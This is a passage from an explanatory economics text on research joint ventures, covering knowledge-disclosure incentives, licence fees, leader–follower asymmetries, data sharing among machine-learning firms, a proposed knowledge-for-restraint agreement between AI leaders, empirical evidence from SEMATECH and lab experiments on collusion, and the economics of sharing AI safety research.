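Members can also keep work out of the venture by doing it in their own private research. Most models treat joint and private research as alternatives, but in *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms do both at once. With two firms, joint research is between 20 and 80 percent of the total, and what partners share also helps their private research. That benefit gives a firm a good reason to join, but because it does both kinds of research, it can send its weaker ideas to the venture and keep the better ones.

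The firms with the most to contribute may be the least willing to cooperate. *To Reveal or Not to Reveal* (Rosenkranz, 2001) models firms that can each observe only their own know-how and that signal their willingness to cooperate by revealing a fraction of it. Non-cooperation is always an equilibrium. Cooperation is also possible when spillovers are low enough, but at intermediate spillover levels there is an equilibrium in which only firms with little know-how cooperate.

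### Paying for disclosure

*Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991) proposes paying the firm that discloses the most. In its model, firms first choose how much of their knowledge to reveal and then race to make an innovation. Others can check what a firm reveals, so it can't exaggerate, but they can't see what it conceals or how hard it works in the race.

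In a simplified version with two firms, A starts with better knowledge than B. A firm that succeeds alone earns 1,000 from the innovation, but if both succeed and compete on price, neither earns anything. Achieving a probability P of success costs 1,000P² with A's knowledge and 2,000P² with B's. If A shares all its knowledge, society does best when each firm chooses a probability of one third.

| Terms | What A does | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
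|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Shares everything | 111 | 111 |
| No payment | Conceals its advantage | 184 | 41 |
| B pays a third of the prize if it succeeds | Shares everything | 222 | 111 |
| B pays a third of the prize if it succeeds | Conceals most of its advantage | 229 | 56 |
| The same, plus an entry fee of 100 | Shares everything | 322 | 11 |
| The same, plus an entry fee of 100 | Conceals most of its advantage | 250 | 0 |

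A loses if it shares without payment. A licence fee of a third of the prize makes sharing much more attractive and gives both firms the right incentive to do research afterwards. If both succeed, A collects the fee instead of competing, because competing would leave it with nothing. But A would still do slightly better by revealing just enough to qualify for the fee. A higher fee might persuade A to reveal more, but it would weaken B's incentive to do research.

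The entry fee avoids this conflict because B pays it before the race, and only if it has learned enough to make entering worthwhile. If A conceals most of its knowledge, B expects to earn only 56 before the fee and stays out, so A does better by sharing everything. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that the two fees together can always produce the ideal amounts of sharing and research, provided the leading firm can also limit how many firms enter. They also find that licence fees alone are enough when success is likely enough or there are many competitors. They acknowledge that competition authorities may object to entry fees and that firms may be unable to afford them.

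The scheme requires an impartial overseer to certify which firm revealed the most, but not to measure how much each of the others knew. This works because Bhattacharya and colleagues assume the best-informed firm has nothing to learn from the rest. That assumption fits poorly when each firm knows something the others don't. *Knowledge as a public good*, by d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, extends the approach to cases where nobody can identify a most knowledgeable firm.

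### Penalties, ownership and resale

If nobody can check what a firm discloses, payments have to depend on something else. Pérez-Castrillo and Sandonís (1997), in *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures*, study a project whose expected cost falls when the partners disclose what they know. According to Atallah, they find that a venture may fail to form because firms can't easily contract on the transfer of know-how, and that penalties can ease the problem.

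Suppose a joint project has an 80 percent chance of success if both partners share fully and a 50 percent chance if one withholds. Withholding is worth 60 to the firm that does it, after allowing for the lower chance of success. If each partner must pay 200 when the project fails, withholding raises a firm's expected penalty by 60, which is just enough to remove the gain. Honest partners still pay 40 each on average, so the project must be worth at least 40 more to each of them than staying out. They can't avoid this cost by paying the penalties to each other, because the two payments would cancel out and neither firm would be deterred.

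A firm can also commit to disclosing its results in the hope that its partner will do the same. Sandonís and a co-author (2003) find that this works only if the partners' technologies complement each other, their absorptive capacity isn't very high, and the innovation has an intermediate value. This rules out many close rivals working on similar problems, because a firm that disclosed its results would mostly be giving them away.

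Ownership may help when a detailed contract can't. A standard result in contract theory is that no more than one party should be able to veto the use of an asset. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999), in *Know-How Disclosure and Incomplete Contracts*, point out that this result assumes ownership affects only people's incentives to invest in their own skills. In a research joint venture, ownership can also affect what partners are willing to disclose, so giving more than one of them a veto may be justified.

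A firm that has disclosed its knowledge to one partner could still sell it to that partner's rival. Bhattacharya and Guriev, in *Knowledge Disclosure, Patents, and Optimal Organization of Research and Development*, consider a research firm selling an unfinished idea to one of two competing developers. The firm can patent the idea and sell it openly, or sell it privately and keep a stake in the buyer's later revenue. If the buyer would earn 1,000 alone but only 400 once its rival had the idea, a seller with a 20 percent stake would lose 120 by selling the idea again, so it would refuse any second offer below 120. Even in a private sale, describing the idea gives part of it away, but only to the chosen buyer, while a patent reveals that part to both developers.

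## What changes when one firm is ahead?

In most of the earlier examples, every firm has the same costs and research ability, so a rule that treats members equally also leaves them equally well off. When one firm is ahead, the same rule can leave the leader worse off than it would be with no agreement.

An equal swap can also hurt a firm that is behind. Suppose two firms exchange results that could cut each firm's unit cost by 10 dollars, but the leader can use everything it receives and the other firm only 40 percent. In the two-firm model, a one-dollar cut in a rival's cost hurts a firm half as much as a one-dollar cut in its own cost helps it. The leader therefore makes 5.3 more units and the other firm makes 0.7 fewer. An equal swap harms any firm that absorbs less than half as much as its partner.

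### A leader with lower costs

In the usual two-firm example with a spillover of 0.2, the leader makes a unit for 100 dollars before any new research, and the follower's unit cost is higher by some gap. Without an agreement, a fifth of each firm's new results leaks to the other, but the know-how behind the leader's lower cost doesn't. Under full cooperation, the leader shares that know-how too, so both firms start with a unit cost of 100 dollars. Each then earns 1,428.6, as in the earlier example, whatever the gap was.

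| Cost gap | Leader, no agreement | Follower, no agreement | Both, no agreement | Both, full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,176.5 | 1,176.5 | 2,353 | 2,857 |
| 5 | 1,326.6 | 928.1 | 2,255 | 2,857 |
| 10 | 1,485.6 | 709.1 | 2,195 | 2,857 |
| 20 | 1,830.6 | 359.3 | 2,190 | 2,857 |
| 30 | 2,211.6 | 127.3 | 2,339 | 2,857 |
| 40 | 2,628.7 | 13.0 | 2,642 | 2,857 |

The leader refuses to cooperate once the gap exceeds about 8.2 dollars, because it then earns more than 1,428.6 on its own. Cooperation would still raise joint profit at every gap up to about 45 dollars, where the follower would otherwise leave the market. When spillovers are higher, the leader refuses at smaller gaps because it already receives more of the follower's research for free. The threshold falls to 6.1 dollars at β = 0.5 and 4.6 dollars at β = 0.8.

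### Paying the leader

At a gap of 20, the leader loses 402 by cooperating and the follower gains 1,069. Any payment from the follower to the leader between those amounts leaves both better off.

The follower could instead pay a larger share of the research budget. At a gap of 20, the two firms spend 816 on research under full cooperation, and the leader would agree if the follower paid at least 810 of it. Beyond a gap of about 20.2, the leader refuses even if the follower pays for everything.

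A licence fee for each unit sold can raise more than a lump sum. If the follower pays 20 dollars a unit and research stays the same, the leader earns 2,635 and the follower 464, so both earn more than they would without an agreement. But the fee also weakens competition, because it raises the follower's cost of selling each unit. Customers pay 121 dollars, compared with 114 with a lump sum and 132 without an agreement.

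The firms can also leave the old know-how out of the agreement and share only new research. At a gap of 20, the leader then earns 2,029 and the follower 486. Neither firm pays the other, but together they realise only about half of the possible gain. The arrangement stops working at a gap of about 34, where the follower sells too little to justify its half of the research.

### When only one side knows the value

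These payments are based on the assumption that both firms know what the know-how is worth. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that it fits the follower's production badly, which would make cooperation worth only 500 to the follower instead of 1,069. Only the follower knows whether it fits. If the leader asks for 500, the follower always accepts, and the leader gains 98 after subtracting its loss of 402. If the leader asks for 1,069, the follower accepts half the time, and the leader gains 334 on average. The leader therefore asks for 1,069, and half the time the talks fail even though both firms would have gained at a price of 450.

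The leader may know better than the follower whether its know-how would be useful to the follower. If the follower thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that it would be, it will pay at most 356. A leader with useful know-how won't sell for less than 402, so only a leader with nothing useful to sell will accept. A fee per unit sold reduces this problem, because a follower that can't use the know-how pays little or nothing. But the firms then have to agree on which units used it.

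### Licences among several firms

With more than two firms, the runner-up may object before the leader does. Ferrer, Owen and Valognes (2011), in *Endogenous Coalitions Formations Through Technology Transfers and Fair Prices*, study firms that share the best technology in their group but still compete for customers. Licence fees are based on the Shapley value, which gives each member its average contribution to the group over every order in which the members could join. In their example, the price is 10 minus total output, and four firms have unit costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Firms left out of a group share technology among themselves.

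| Group | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing at all | 10.24 | 4.84 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 10.50 | 5.18 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Firms 1, 2 and 3 | 11.46 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 0 |
| All four | 10.32 | 3.73 | 1.25 | 0.70 |

Once firms 1 and 2 have an agreement, firm 1 would like to license firm 3 as well, because it would earn 11.46 instead of 10.50. Firm 2 would refuse, because it would face a stronger competitor and receive little of the fee. Within the group of three, firm 3 pays 3.97 for its licence and firm 2 pays only 1.25, since firm 2 had less to learn.

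Ferrer and colleagues call the group of all four unstable. Their formal test doesn't establish this, because it checks only whether a single member would do better alone, and none would. But their figures show that firms 1, 2 and 3 all earn more if they exclude firm 4, which can't stay in business without the technology. Firms 2 and 3 even earn less in the group of four than they would if nobody shared anything. Licence fees can therefore bring a leader into an agreement without bringing in every firm.

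### Different kinds of lead

Which firm should pay the other depends on what the leader is better at. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model to firms that differ in both production costs and research costs. The firms can set research budgets jointly, but doing so doesn't change the spillover. In the simulations, the larger firm always does more research and sells more. A joint budget raises total profit at every spillover level but one, as in the symmetric model, but it doesn't always raise each firm's own profit. Here are the results for two of the paper's cases at full spillover.

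| Leader's advantage | Leader, separate budgets | Leader, joint budget | Follower, separate budgets | Follower, joint budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research costs one fifth as much | 1,285.3 | 1,283.0 | 1,288.4 | 1,295.3 |
| Unit cost of 10 instead of 50 | 1,753.4 | 1,762.2 | 576.5 | 574.8 |

A firm with cheaper research loses from the joint budget, because the most profitable plan has it do five sixths of the research and pay five sixths of the bill, while both firms get the same cost reduction. Both would gain if they split the bill evenly, each earning about 1,289. A firm with cheaper production gains from the joint budget because it sells more units, so each dollar off unit cost is worth more to it. It could pay the follower 2 to agree and still be better off.

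Lukatch and Plasmans contradict themselves about which leader favours the joint budget. When describing their simulations, they write that the research leader favours it and the production leader opposes it, but in their conclusions they write the reverse. The figures in the table support the conclusions, and so does the same calculation at zero spillover.

They also consider firms that collude on output as well as research. In this case, both firms do research, but only the one with lower production costs makes anything. The other sells nothing, so it would agree only in return for a payment.

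Even identical firms may want to divide research unequally. Salant and Shaffer examined this possibility in 1998. Lukatch and Plasmans summarise the result as showing that lopsided solutions yield less than the best profit, but in the two-firm model this depends on the cost of research. With a joint budget, unequal research earns more in total than equal research whenever

bγ < 2(1 − β)²

Shifting research from one firm to the other widens the gap between their outputs, which raises their combined market earnings but also the total cost of research. The gain exceeds the cost when research is cheap and little of it spills over. At γ = 1.5 and zero spillover, the two firms earn 2,609 together if they do equal research and 2,857 if one does all of it. The firm that does none then earns only 204, compared with 1,304 under equal research, so it would need to be paid at least 1,100 to be no worse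 off. When research is more expensive, at γ = 4, equal research is best at every level of spillover. Equal research is also best whenever the firms share everything, because they then have the same production costs however they divide the work.

### When knowledge flows only one way

A firm that is behind may have nothing to teach the leader. Amir and Wooders model this case in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures*, where knowledge leaks only from the firm that does more research to the one that does less. They find that two firms that start out identical never do the same amount of research. One becomes an innovator and the other an imitator, and they end up different sizes.

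A simple example shows why neither firm wants to stay level. Suppose the firm that does less research receives half of the difference. If the firms are level and one does an extra unit of research, its production cost falls by a dollar and its rival's by 50 cents, so its output rises by half a unit. If it does one unit less, its production cost rises by only 50 cents, because it gets the rest from its rival, and its output falls by a third of a unit. An extra unit of research costs about as much as doing one unit less saves, so at least one of the two moves is profitable.

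When knowledge leaks only from the innovator to the imitator, the two firms have different reasons to form a joint venture. The imitator already receives part of the innovator's research, and the innovator receives nothing in return. *Effects of One-Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999) finds that a joint laboratory always benefits consumers under these conditions, but raises profits only under stricter assumptions than those needed when knowledge flows both ways. A gap between two labs may therefore result from how knowledge leaks, and it could reopen after an agreement closes it.

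### Firms with unequal data

Competing firms that train machine-learning models face the same problem with data. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) describes firms whose unit costs fall as they get more data, though each extra data point helps less than the one before. In this setting, two firms pool their data only if both expect higher profits.

A firm agrees to share data only if its rival holds a large enough share of the combined data. For nearly identical products, Cournot competition and a cost saving that depends on 1/n, where n is the number of data points, the rival needs at least 41 percent, so a firm with more than 1.4 times its rival's data refuses. If the products are only half as similar, the minimum falls to 33 percent, and the leader will share with a rival that has half as much data. Harder learning tasks also make sharing more likely,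 because extra data stays useful for longer, but the effect is small here. If the cost saving depends on 1/√n instead, the minimum for nearly identical products falls only from 41 to 40 percent.

Two firms that would reject a full swap of data can still agree to a lopsided one, without any payment, if they are allowed to share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the firms agree on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. The smaller firm then shares all its data, and the larger one shares an amount that depends on its lead. For nearly identical products, a firm with 1.25 times its rival's data shares about 64 percent of it, one with twice as much shares 13 percent, and one with ten times as much shares 0.1 percent.

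A universal data-sharing agreement is harder to reach when there are more firms. Tsoy and Konstantinov consider a treaty under which all firms share data with each other, but only if every firm signs. The firm with the most data has the most to lose, so its choice decides whether the treaty takes effect. If its rivals all have equal amounts of data and products are nearly identical, it signs only when it has less than 1.41 times as much data as each rival in an industry of two firms, 1.30 times in an industry of three, and 1.19 times in an industry of five.

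Another possible arrangement is a treaty whose signatories share data only among themselves. If any firm signs, every firm with less data signs too, so any firms that stay out are those with the most to share. In simulations where firms take turns proposing groups, starting with the largest firm, groups are smaller on average when products are more alike and when the learning task is easier.

All of this assumes that the firms draw their data from the same source and know how much their rivals have. A small firm with unusual data could be worth more as a partner than its size suggests, but it would first have to convince the leader of that.

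### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might share knowledge in return for something other than money or knowledge. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a leader in AI share some of its discoveries with a follower that agrees to stop competing for the most powerful systems. Their model is of two countries, but they suggest that similar monitoring problems would arise between companies.

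In each period, a player can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both players. Each discovery has some chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, benefits the winner in every later period and harms the loser. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either player breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently.

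When one firm is ahead, it can share its older discoveries with a follower that does no research of its own. The leader can then be sure of winning, and the follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the follower receives only what the leader has already tested. But the leader earns half as much from each older discovery it shares, because the two firms split the benefit.

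Whether the leader and the follower agree to share depends on how far apart they are. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up the race, with or without an agreement. If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the follower keeps doing research however far behind it is. The leader will then share only if the follower is close enough to threaten it, and the follower will agree only if it is far enough behind to give up its chance of winning. In one example, the agreement works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The follower prefers to race when the gap is one, and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more.

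Raising the stakes can therefore make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost in that example from 4 to 1 per period, no gap between the firms allows an agreement, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to share anything. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap allows an agreement, whatever the stakes.

The proposal also explains why a leader might share knowledge instead of paying. The side payments in the cost example need a court or other authority to enforce them. Without one, a follower that takes a lump sum can keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the follower falls further behind each period until it is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. A follower that expects this refuses the deal from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its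 word. Payments can still work, especially when discoveries are rare and the gap widens slowly, and sometimes they work where sharing knowledge doesn't.

Stafford and Trager test the agreement against cheating in two ways. In one version, the follower can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an accident occurs. The agreement can survive if accidents are likely or severe, or if the breakthrough is probably far away. In the other, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. After a long run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to give, and the follower can't tell this from cheating. Neither version allows both sides to hide things at once, which is more likely between secretive rivals.

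The model also doesn't specify how to measure a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. A harder problem is that the follower agrees to give up any chance at the breakthrough and to accept the loss when the leader achieves it, while nothing in the agreement limits what the leader may then do. The model doesn't cover more than two players, where a leader would have to keep several followers at suitable distances at once.

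Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, since many of these countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Some scholars deny that the United States meant the treaty as a trade, though Stafford and Trager show that other countries demanded the civilian provisions before they would sign. They also cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, because civilian and weapons programs use much of the same knowledge. A leader in AI would run a similar risk if the discoveries it shared also helped the follower towards the breakthrough that the follower had promised not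 to pursue.

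## Do real consortia and experiments behave as the models predict?

The models compare what a firm earns inside an agreement with what it would earn outside, but in real industries economists can observe only one of the two. They also have to infer the spillover β from surveys, patents or company accounts. Firms that join research ventures tend to be larger and to do more research than firms that stay out, so a difference between the two groups may predate the agreement. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the experimenter sets β and decides who can cooperate, but the players are usually students playing for small sums.

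### Do larger spillovers lead to more cooperation?

In the two-firm example, joint budgeting gains nothing at β = 0.5 and gains more as β moves away from 0.5 in either direction. More leakage should therefore make rivals more willing to cooperate only when β is already above 0.5. French firms' answers to the Europe-wide Community Innovation Survey of 2002 fit this pattern. Spillovers made competitors significantly more likely to cooperate only above a threshold, and the effect grew with the amount of information that firms reported receiving from competitors. But these reports are only a rough measure of β, so the survey is better evidence for the predicted pattern than for a threshold of 0.5.

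Cooperation could also cause spillovers, rather than the reverse. Atallah reports that Cassiman and Veugelers found, in a sample of Belgian manufacturers, that firms tend to receive more spillovers when they cooperate on research. Partners who share results will report learning from each other, whether or not leaks led them to cooperate.

An experiment can separate the two. In *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?* (Suetens, 2008), 114 students at Tilburg University played rival sellers in 57 fixed pairs. Over 35 rounds, they chose a price every round and a research level every five rounds. Some pairs had no spillover and the others had full spillover. In 31 pairs, the players could also sign binding contracts that set the same research level for both.

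Players signed significantly more contracts under full spillover than under no spillover, even though the model predicted a slightly smaller gain from cooperating (23 a round, compared with 28). Suetens suggests that players used contracts for a lot of research to signal that they were also willing to keep prices high. With no spillover, the profitable contract is for less research, so this signal is harder to send.

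### Do agreements change research in the predicted direction?

In Suetens's experiment, sellers compete on price and their goods differ, so the spillover threshold is about 0.43 instead of one half. She tests two spillover levels, one well below the threshold and one well above it.

| Spillover (β) | Contracts available? | Predicted research | Average research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 17.4 | 19.9 |
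| 0 | Yes | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| 1 | No | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 1 | Yes | 10.0 | 17.4 |

The averages in the "Yes" rows include rounds in which nobody signed. When pairs signed, the amount of research they did changed in the predicted direction. With no spillover, they did less research than the model predicts for separate budgets, and with full spillover they did more, exceeding even the joint optimum.

Surprisingly, players who couldn't make contracts (third row) did more than twice as much research as the model predicts, and about as much as it predicts under a joint budget. They took advantage of each other's research far less than the theory predicts. If managers behaved the same way, an agreement would add less than the formulas suggest. But managers may behave differently from students, because they answer to shareholders and have more practice making these decisions.

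In *Cooperation in the Classroom*, Goeree and Hinloopen (2005) turned the model of Kamien, Muller and Zang into a teaching exercise. With full spillover, their formulas predict that each seller will invest about 2 units when deciding alone and 9 when deciding jointly. They ran the exercise at a summer school attended mostly by officials from the Dutch competition authority, the telecom regulator and the economics ministry. Joint decisions raised investment significantly, as predicted, but across their classes the amounts didn't always match the theory.

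Both experiments made research agreements binding, so players could refuse to sign but couldn't sign and then underspend. The results are therefore evidence about what rivals would agree to, but little evidence about whether they would keep an agreement they could break.

### Who joins, and how long do ventures last?

The models predict that agreements among all firms in an industry will be rare, and none of the 27 agreements in Combs's 1986 review, mentioned earlier, was industry-wide. Atallah also cites Peck's observation, from the same year, that industry-wide ventures generally deal with regulatory problems facing the whole industry.

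*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) provides similar evidence from a larger sample of 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 under the US National Cooperative Research Act, which gives registered ventures milder antitrust treatment. In ventures that included direct competitors, a firm met on average about 8 percent of its competitors in any one venture and about 15 percent across all its ventures. In 1999, for example, the oil company Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors across its ventures, but no more than 5 in any one.

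These percentages probably understate how much of a market the ventures covered. The median industry in the data has 34 firms, whereas Duso and other co-authors found that a market in European merger cases had about ten. The figures also don't show why the ventures were small. Members may have excluded rivals, as the models predict when spillovers are low, outsiders may have preferred to wait for leaks, or larger ventures may have been too expensive to coordinate. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on who applied and who was refused.

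The assumption that members share everything with each other also fits many agreements badly. Atallah cites Mariti and Smiley's study of 70 agreements that European firms made in 1980. A two-way exchange of information motivated 29 percent of them, and a one-way flow motivated 41 percent.

Many ventures are also short-lived. In a 1989 study reported by Atallah, Kogut found that joint ventures were highly unstable, often because the business failed or the partners couldn't govern it together. Ventures that did more research were more stable. Bureth and colleagues argued in 1997 that the kind of research matters too, because firms lose little by leaving work that yields only general, abstract knowledge. Some ventures end because they have finished their work, so a short life isn't evidence of cheating. The European ventures that Miyagiwa and colleagues studied, for example, had to state a duration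 before they started.

### Did SEMATECH's members do less research?

Economists have examined SEMATECH more closely than any other consortium. Fourteen US chipmakers formed it in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods. The US Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could do any other research on its own. The arrangement doesn't match any of the four regimes in the models, because members set a joint budget and shared results for one part of their research and used the rest to compete with each other.

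Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how SEMATECH membership affected a firm's total research spending. If the consortium committed firms to research that benefits everyone, spending could rise by up to 1 percent of sales, the amount of the dues. If it let them avoid duplicating each other's work, spending should fall. They compared 6 members with 65 other companies between 1970 and 1993, controlling for each firm's usual level of research, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership appeared to lower research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year across the members in the sample.

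Irwin and Klenow's framework also gives a rough estimate of how much members gained from the joint research. If 14 equal members each pay dues of 1 percent of sales and the government matches them, the joint budget equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If a member's total research spending, including dues, falls by 1.4 percent of sales, it has cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales. Each dollar of the joint budget then replaced only about 9 cents of a member's own research, whereas in the models a dollar spent by a partner under full sharing is worth as much as a dollar of one's own.

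These figures are less reliable than they look. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the estimates for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and one figure was a hundred times too large. The corrected estimate for 1970 to 1993 is a fall of 1.5 percentage points if larger firms are given more weight, and practically zero if all firms are weighted equally.

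The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members made a broad range of chips, while 12 of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang extended the data to 1998 and added 46 firms, but with every firm counted equally, their estimates ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which firms they included. They conclude only that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' spending somewhat.

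Even if spending clearly fell, members might have learned as much as before at lower cost, or they might have invested too little in research, as firms do in the models when they share results without a joint budget. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity to find out which had happened, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell. Flamm and Wang point out that sharing can also increase research. Suppose two firms each need preliminary work costing 120 before a private project that costs 50 and earns 150. Neither would start alone, because it would spend 170 to earn 150. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 110 and makes a profit of 40.

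### Exit and exclusion at SEMATECH

SEMATECH's founders tried to keep its benefits to themselves. They barred foreign-owned firms and turned one away in 1988 (Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi's US subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang name NEC). At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's knowledge for the first two years. Non-members and suppliers objected strongly to the equipment delay. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early.

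The minimum fee discouraged small companies as well. A firm with $50 million in sales would have paid 2 percent of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent. Executives at smaller firms also said they couldn't spare their best engineers for a year or more.

SEMATECH shifted money from its own laboratory to equipment makers. Its spending on projects with these suppliers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. Because suppliers could sell the improved equipment to anyone, more of the benefit reached outsiders. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, and all three complained about the new direction. The models predict that firms will leave when more of the benefit leaks to outsiders, but these three may have left because they wanted different research.

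Other evidence also suggests that non-members gained. Atallah cites a 1994 report by Grindley and co-authors that SEMATECH's results benefited non-members as well as members. Flamm and Wang describe a 1996 dissertation by Horrigan on how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products gained strongly, members that only made chips gained little, and some non-members seemed to gain too. However, share prices measure investors' expectations, so these gains are not direct evidence of what firms learned.

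Yet 11 of the 14 members remained after the departures, although any of them could leave on two years' notice. When the government subsidy ended in 1996, they kept funding SEMATECH and contributed more than they had before. Irwin and Klenow had argued that if the purpose was to fund research that benefits everyone, the subsidy was crucial to holding the group together. The members' behaviour suggests that the subsidy was not crucial by then. SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies, and when Flamm and Wang wrote, its successor had eight US members and five foreign ones.

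### Japanese consortia

Atallah reports that Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found larger knowledge spillovers within Japanese consortia, and that the reason research managers most often gave for joining was access to other members' complementary knowledge. This supports the assumption that membership raises the spillover between partners. But members usually kept separate laboratories, which according to Fransman (1990) leads to less sharing than a joint laboratory does.

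Technology leaders were more reluctant than other firms to join some of the Japanese consortia. This is consistent with the two-firm example, in which a leader refuses full cooperation once its cost advantage exceeds about 8 dollars. The Japanese evidence doesn't show how large a lead makes a firm reluctant, or whether a payment would have persuaded the leaders to join.

Selection also makes it hard to isolate a consortium's effect on learning, because firms with related technology are more likely to join the same consortium and would probably learn from each other without it. The 2025 network study by Hsieh and colleagues allows for this, but its results depend on how well its model describes how firms choose partners.

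### Does joint research lead to collusion?

Economists rarely have the price and cost data that would reveal collusion directly, so Duso and colleagues look at market shares instead. To see why, suppose three firms each have a unit cost of 40, the price is 100 minus total output, and two of the firms form a venture.

| What the two members do | Their combined market share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 55 |
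| Cut their unit cost to 34 | 75% | 52 |
| Collude on output | 50% | 60 |
| Both | 57% | 58 |

When firms collude, they sell less and their rival fills part of the gap, so their market share falls and the price rises. If they also cut costs, whether their share rises or falls shows which effect is larger. In this example, unit cost would have to fall by 15 to offset the collusion.

Duso and colleagues applied this test to listed US companies from 1986 to 1999. On average, joining a venture had no significant effect on market share. Ventures among firms that didn't compete raised market share, while ventures among competitors lowered it, most clearly where a firm's ventures together formed a large network. They consider networks risky when they include at least 18 percent of a firm's direct competitors. The published article, *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), keeps the main conclusion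 that large networks among competitors encourage collusion and harm consumers. Because firms choose whether to join, the analysis uses characteristics such as earlier patents to correct for that choice. The correction works only if these characteristics affect market share solely by influencing whether a firm joins.

The test also assumes that members' research doesn't help outsiders. In the earlier ten-firm example with leakage of 0.9, sharing raises outsiders' sales by more than members', so members lose market share even though nobody colludes and the price falls. Leakage can't easily explain the whole pattern, since ventures among non-competitors raised market share, but outsiders can probably make more use of what leaks from a venture among their own rivals.

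In 1993 the US government strengthened its leniency programme, which rewards cartel members for confessing. Helland and Goeree (2010), as summarised by Duso and colleagues, found that fewer firms joined registered ventures afterwards, which suggests that some had been using them to collude. This evidence is indirect, because joining could have fallen for other reasons at the same time.

Suetens's experiment measured prices directly. Her scale runs from 0, the competitive price, to 1, the price that maximises the pair's joint profit.

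| Spillover (β) | No contracts available | Contracts available, none signed | Research contract signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

Prices were much higher in rounds with a research contract, even though players couldn't talk or make any agreement about prices. Full price collusion would have raised profit by 29 to 39 percent, compared with 3 to 9 percent for joint research.

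Selection could still affect this result. Suetens decided which pairs could sign a contract, but each pair chose whether to sign, and cooperative people may both sign contracts and keep prices high. She partly addresses this by looking at 20 pairs that signed in some rounds and not in others. Their prices were also higher when they had a contract. In a further test under full spillover, players changed partners every five rounds. Prices were lower overall but again higher after a contract, though this test had only five independent groups.

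Players also seem to have punished partners who wouldn't sign a research agreement. By the last round of each five-round cycle, pairs that had failed to sign one charged significantly lower prices than pairs that never had the option.

The instructions told players how many rounds there would be, so in theory price collusion should never have started. Instead it grew during the experiment and fell in the final round, most sharply among pairs with a contract. Goeree and Hinloopen likewise saw sellers raise output in the last round in most of their classes. Knowing when the game would end did lead players to cheat, but much later than if they had reasoned backward from the last round.

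## How does safety research differ from research that cuts costs?

In the models so far, research lowers a firm's own costs and makes it a stronger competitor. But if an accident at any one AI lab could destroy the business of all of them, each lab gains when its rivals become safer. A lab therefore has a reason to share its safety research even with a rival that shares nothing in return.

### When sharing a safety result pays

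Suppose lab A has found a way to make AI systems safer and already uses it. A must decide whether to give it to lab B. Let S be A's stake, the value of everything it would lose in a disaster. Let Δp be the fall in the chance that B causes a disaster, and L the profit A loses because the result also improves B's product. Sharing pays if

Δp × S > L

(Strictly, L should be multiplied by the chance that B causes no disaster, since A can't lose sales after one. When that chance is close to 1, this makes little difference.)

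In the first two-firm example, the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 40 to make, and each firm earns 400 a year. If a lab values each year's profit at nine tenths of the previous year's, its current and future profits are worth 4,000 in total, and a disaster would wipe them out. If B has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and A's result would cut this to 3 percent, the lower risk is worth 0.02 × 4,000 = 80 to A.

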